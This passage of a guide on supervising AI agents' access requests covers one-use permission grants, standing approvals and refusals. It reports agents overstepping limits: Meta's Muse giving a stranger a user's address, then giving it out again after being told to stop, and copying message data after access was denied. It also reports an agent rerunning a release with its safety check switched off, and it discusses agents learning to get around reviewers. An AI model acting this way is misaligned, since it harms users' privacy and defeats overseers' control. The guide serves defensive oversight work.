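| Onward delegation | None. The agent may not let another agent use the grant or ask the recipient to contact anyone on its behalf |

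Software can enforce the grant's recipient, content and expiry, but it can do little to enforce the purpose or to stop the retired engineer from forwarding the message. The lead engineer should therefore read the reply before putting it in the sandbox. Any further question needs a new grant.

The rule against onward delegation matters even inside one company, because agents often hand parts of their work to other agents, called subagents. A subagent receives the main agent's instructions where a user's message would normally go, so, as Anthropic points out, every task looks fully authorised from inside the subagent. Claude Code's reviewer model therefore checks a task when the main agent hands it over, while it can still detect that the agent, not the user, came up with the task. It checks again when the results come back, in case the subagent has read planted instructions.

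### A permission that works once

A grant for one message is only as narrow as the software that enforces it. In Biometric Update, Vuppala works through a design for such grants with an invented employee, Emily, who asks an assistant to get her viewing access to a dashboard:

1. Emily's sign-in establishes who she is, but her request describes an outcome, not a permission. The system finds the exact dashboard and checks that she may ask for it. If two dashboards match, she chooses one.
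2. The agent shows her exactly what it will submit, and she confirms.
3. The system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access.
4. The request system compares the agent's submission with that record and accepts a match once. A different dashboard or a higher level of access requires a new confirmation. If nobody uses the permission, it expires.

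Two extensions of OAuth, a widely used standard for letting a program act for a user without the user's password, provide the building blocks. OAuth Token Exchange lets the agent act for Emily under its own name, with both identities on record. Rich Authorization Requests let a program ask for one action on one resource, where an ordinary request might cover a whole category. Applied to the retired engineer's message, they would change the agent's permission like this:

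| | Ordinary mail login | One-action grant |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The lead engineer, as far as the mail service can tell | The pumping-station agent, on behalf of the lead engineer |
| Permitted action | Send mail | Send the approved message |
| Recipient | Anyone | The retired engineer |
| Number of uses | Unlimited until someone withdraws the login | One, before Friday |

Token Exchange covers the row on who acts, and Rich Authorization Requests covers the action and the recipient. The receiving service has to enforce the limit of one use by recording that it has already accepted the request. The company has to decide what the lead engineer may delegate, since neither standard does, and the receiving service has to enforce that decision. If the company's mail service offers only a general permission to send, the company would need a small program in front of it to check each message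 against the grant.

A system may save a request and then lose the connection before confirming it. In Vuppala's design, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A mail tool built the same way wouldn't send a second copy of an email after a retry.

The approval also has to come from a person. If the agent can click its own approve button, the record doesn't show that a person approved the request, so for riskier requests Vuppala recommends requiring something an agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint check. He also recommends checking both people's authority again just before access begins, because the person who asked may have changed jobs and the approver may have lost the right to approve.

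He suggests three tests before relying on such a system, and they are easy to adapt to email. The company could first send an approved message to a test address, where one message should arrive. It could then have the agent try a different address without approval, and nothing should arrive. Finally, it could break the connection halfway through a third attempt, and exactly one message should arrive.

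### Approvals that outlast the occasion

Products often encourage wider grants than this because people dislike answering the same prompt twice. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's personal agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Muse agreed to sell his keyboard and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late that evening, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" even though Robb was out and knew nothing about the visit.

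Reports of the price conflict. Mint reports that Muse accepted an offer of $600, but NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes screenshots showing an asking price of CA$15. Lautier's *L'IA Muse de Meta envoie un parfait inconnu chez cet utilisateur* reports that Muse agreed to CA$10 without asking. The $600 figure is probably a mistake, but the price matters less than whether Muse had permission to agree to it.

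Robb had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, but he expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). When he reviewed the activity with Meta, he learned that the permission also covered a reply template containing his address. A Meta executive said the company had found "no breach of privacy controls". That may well be true, because the setting could have worked as Meta designed it and still allowed much more than Robb intended.

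Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate system, Sentinel, that allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or sends it to the user. SiliconANGLE explains that Sentinel first looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and asks the user only if it finds none. This design helps to explain how, after "Allow Always", a message that gave a stranger Robb's address could pass under the same policy as one that said the keyboard was still available.

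Robb then told Muse to stop giving out the address and asked some friends to test it. Muse gave the address to five more people, according to *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis that retells a Guardian report. This is Robb's account, but it is a good reason to withdraw a permission in the settings and not just in conversation. But Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Los Angeles Times that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen.

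An approval can also last longer than the user realises. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running agents in a sandbox, blocks connections to any host that isn't on its allowlist, then shows the operator the host, the port and the program that tried to connect. According to NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval* (2026), an approval becomes part of the sandbox's running policy and stays there after a restart, until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox.

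An approval that lasts until the sandbox is recreated is convenient for a software library that the agent needs every day. In a six-week project, though, nobody may have a reason to recreate the sandbox, so a mail server that the lead engineer approved in the second week for one message could still be reachable in the sixth. The operator might wrongly assume that restarting the sandbox had cleared the approval. To avoid leaving the access open, the lead engineer could send the message from outside the sandbox, or save the agent's work and rebuild the sandbox after the message is sent.

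A standing approval is reasonable when the action is narrow, frequent and easy to undo. Emailing someone outside the company doesn't qualify because it is hard to undo. When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code drops broad standing approvals that would let the agent run any shell command or Python program, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run code formatters. Anthropic also found that its reviewer model sometimes treated approval of one action as consent for a later, similar one, and comments that "one approval isn't a pattern".

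### What a no should contain

A bare "no" leaves the agent with the same task and less idea of how to do it. For the engineer at the competitor, the lead engineer could write:

> You may not contact her, because any question would reveal to a competitor that we are redesigning the station. I will ask the retired engineer and put his answer in the project folder. If he doesn't know, keep the delay at 90 seconds, make it adjustable, and list the reason as unknown in your report.

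The reason applies to everyone else at the competitor too, so it also helps the agent with requests it hasn't made yet. The phone call gives the agent a permitted way to get the information. The last sentence changes the task so that the agent can finish without that information. The reason doesn't have to be complete. If the real worry is a confidential bid, the lead engineer can leave the bid out, because anything in the reply will stay in the agent's context and could turn up in a later message.

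In Vuppala's design, when the assistant can't grant Emily access, it tells her that her request is waiting for approval and offers a backup approver if the company has named one. The system records the refused attempt in a log that the agent can't edit and links it to her original request, so an investigator can later see what the agent tried.

Software has to enforce a refusal too. In another complaint about Muse that Lautier describes, the columnist Jason Aten found that its Mac app had copied more than 187,000 rows of his message database after he had denied it access to his messages. A supervisor who refuses a request should check that the agent can't do what was refused.

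### What agents do after a refusal

Agents often find an acceptable solution after a refusal. Trębacz and colleagues report that, inside OpenAI, Codex does so after more than half of the reviewer's denials.

Claude Code works in much the same way and asks a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available to ask, it shuts down. Letting the agent continue after a denial also limits the disruption from the reviewer's mistakes, since a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry. If each mistaken block ended the session, long tasks would rarely finish. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured, a session of 500 harmless actions would have about an 87% chance of at least one mistaken block, assuming the errors were independent.

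The limits on repeated denials guard against an agent that keeps trying after it is refused. OpenAI also stops a run after repeated denials, to make Codex less likely to learn by trial and error how to get past the reviewer, and it monitors for attempts to do so. A supervisor should look at what the agent did after a denial, since "found another way" can describe a better solution or a workaround. If the lead engineer refused contact with the competitor's engineer, estimating the settling time from the drawings would be a better solution, while getting the retired engineer to ask the competitor's engineer the same question would be a workaround.

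The danger grows when the agent has no permitted way to succeed. In the July 2026 hacking test described earlier, many of the tasks were impossible as set. Technology podcast host Dwarkesh Patel notes that none of the agents on the unauthorised message board tried to alert a human. OpenAI had trained those agents to be very persistent, so others may behave differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped and reported the problem in the tool-choice tests.

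A supervisor can reduce the pressure by accepting "I can't do this with the access I have" as a result. For the redesign, that means accepting a final report that lists the reason for the delay as unknown. The agent can't honestly complete the task if the client insists on a shorter delay and a documented justification for it, while the lead engineer refuses every source of that justification. Someone then has to change the requirement or supply the evidence.

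### Whether refusals teach agents not to ask

Supervisors may worry that an agent that keeps hearing "no" will stop asking and act on its own. They may also worry that an agent that keeps hearing "yes" will ask for more than it needs. A simple model shows that the two worries are compatible. Suppose a developer trains an agent by rewarding it for progress on its task. On average, asking for access earns

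*gV* + (1 − *g*)*A* − *c*

where *g* is the chance of a grant, *V* is what the access adds to the task, *A* is what the agent can achieve with the alternative that comes with a refusal, and *c* is the cost of the delay. Going around the restriction earns *sV* − *F*, where *s* is the chance that it works and *F* is the expected penalty.

With invented values of *V* = 10, *c* = 0.5, *s* = 0.4 and *F* = 1, going around the restriction earns 3.

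| How the supervisor answers | Reward for asking |
|---|---|
| Grants 30% of requests and offers nothing with a refusal | 2.5 |
| Grants 30% and offers a useful alternative worth 6 | 6.7 |
| Grants 90% and offers nothing with a refusal | 8.5 |

When a supervisor refuses a request without offering an alternative, the agent gains more by going around the restriction than by asking. Offering a useful alternative makes asking the better option, even if the supervisor approves no more requests than before. A sandbox tight enough to bring *s* close to zero has the same effect.

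An agent trained under a supervisor who grants nearly every request would learn to ask for permissions it hardly needs. Suppose an extra permission would add only 1 to the value of the task, and asking for it subtracts 0.5. The expected gain from asking is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if the supervisor grants 90% of requests, but 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 if the supervisor grants 30%.

The model describes what training would reward, and one refusal at the pumping station doesn't retrain the agent. But the refusal stays in the agent's context, and if the agent keeps notes, a later session may read that requests for email fail. How much either effect matters is unknown. No published experiment seems to have varied the answers an agent gets and measured how often it asks later. Trębacz and colleagues measured whether Codex recovered from a denial, but not whether it made fewer requests afterwards. Zhang and colleagues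 counted how often agents consulted the user but didn't test whether earlier answers changed that.

An experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give agents the same series of tasks, randomly assign the first few requests to a grant, a bare refusal or a refusal with an alternative, and count how often the agents later ask for access or try to get around the limits. To learn how these answers affect models when used in training, they would also have to train a separate model on each kind of answer.

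Until someone does this, bare refusals look like the greater danger. An unnecessary request is visible and takes a few minutes to handle, while an action the agent took without asking may go unnoticed for weeks. The supervisor therefore has reason to make refusals useful and to answer quickly, since delay also makes asking less worthwhile, but not to grant access just to encourage the agent. The lead engineer could also check after each grant whether the agent used the access, and grant less next time if it didn't.

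### Signs that call for escalation

Some requests need the attention of the security team or the agent's named owner as well as the lead engineer. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so the first step is to check:

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wants the exchange kept secret from the client or from its own supervisors | It is trying to protect confidential information | Who would be left out, and why |
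| It repeats a refused request in new wording | It has learned something new | Whether anything has changed except the wording |
| It makes a series of small requests that add up to a refused one | The work comes in stages | What the agent could do if it got all of them |
| It makes a request soon after reading outside text | The text mentioned a useful person | Whether the text contains planted instructions |
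| It acts before the answer arrives, or tries another login | It misread its permissions | The sandbox and network logs |
| It asks to change its own permissions, logging or monitoring | A faulty setting is blocking its work | Whether a person can fix the fault instead |

Requests to change logging or permissions should go to the security team even when the explanation is convincing, because a mistake in either could hide later mistakes. Claude Code's reviewer blocks such changes by default. It also blocks attempts to skip a safety check. In one such attempt that Anthropic describes, a check stopped an agent from releasing software, and the agent tried again with an option that turned the check off.

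While someone investigates, the company should suspend the agent's outside access and keep its logs, including the text it read before the request. The investigator shouldn't be the person with the deadline. The agent can usually keep working inside the sandbox, but if the logs suggest that it is following someone else's instructions or has been looking for a way out, the company should stop it altogether.
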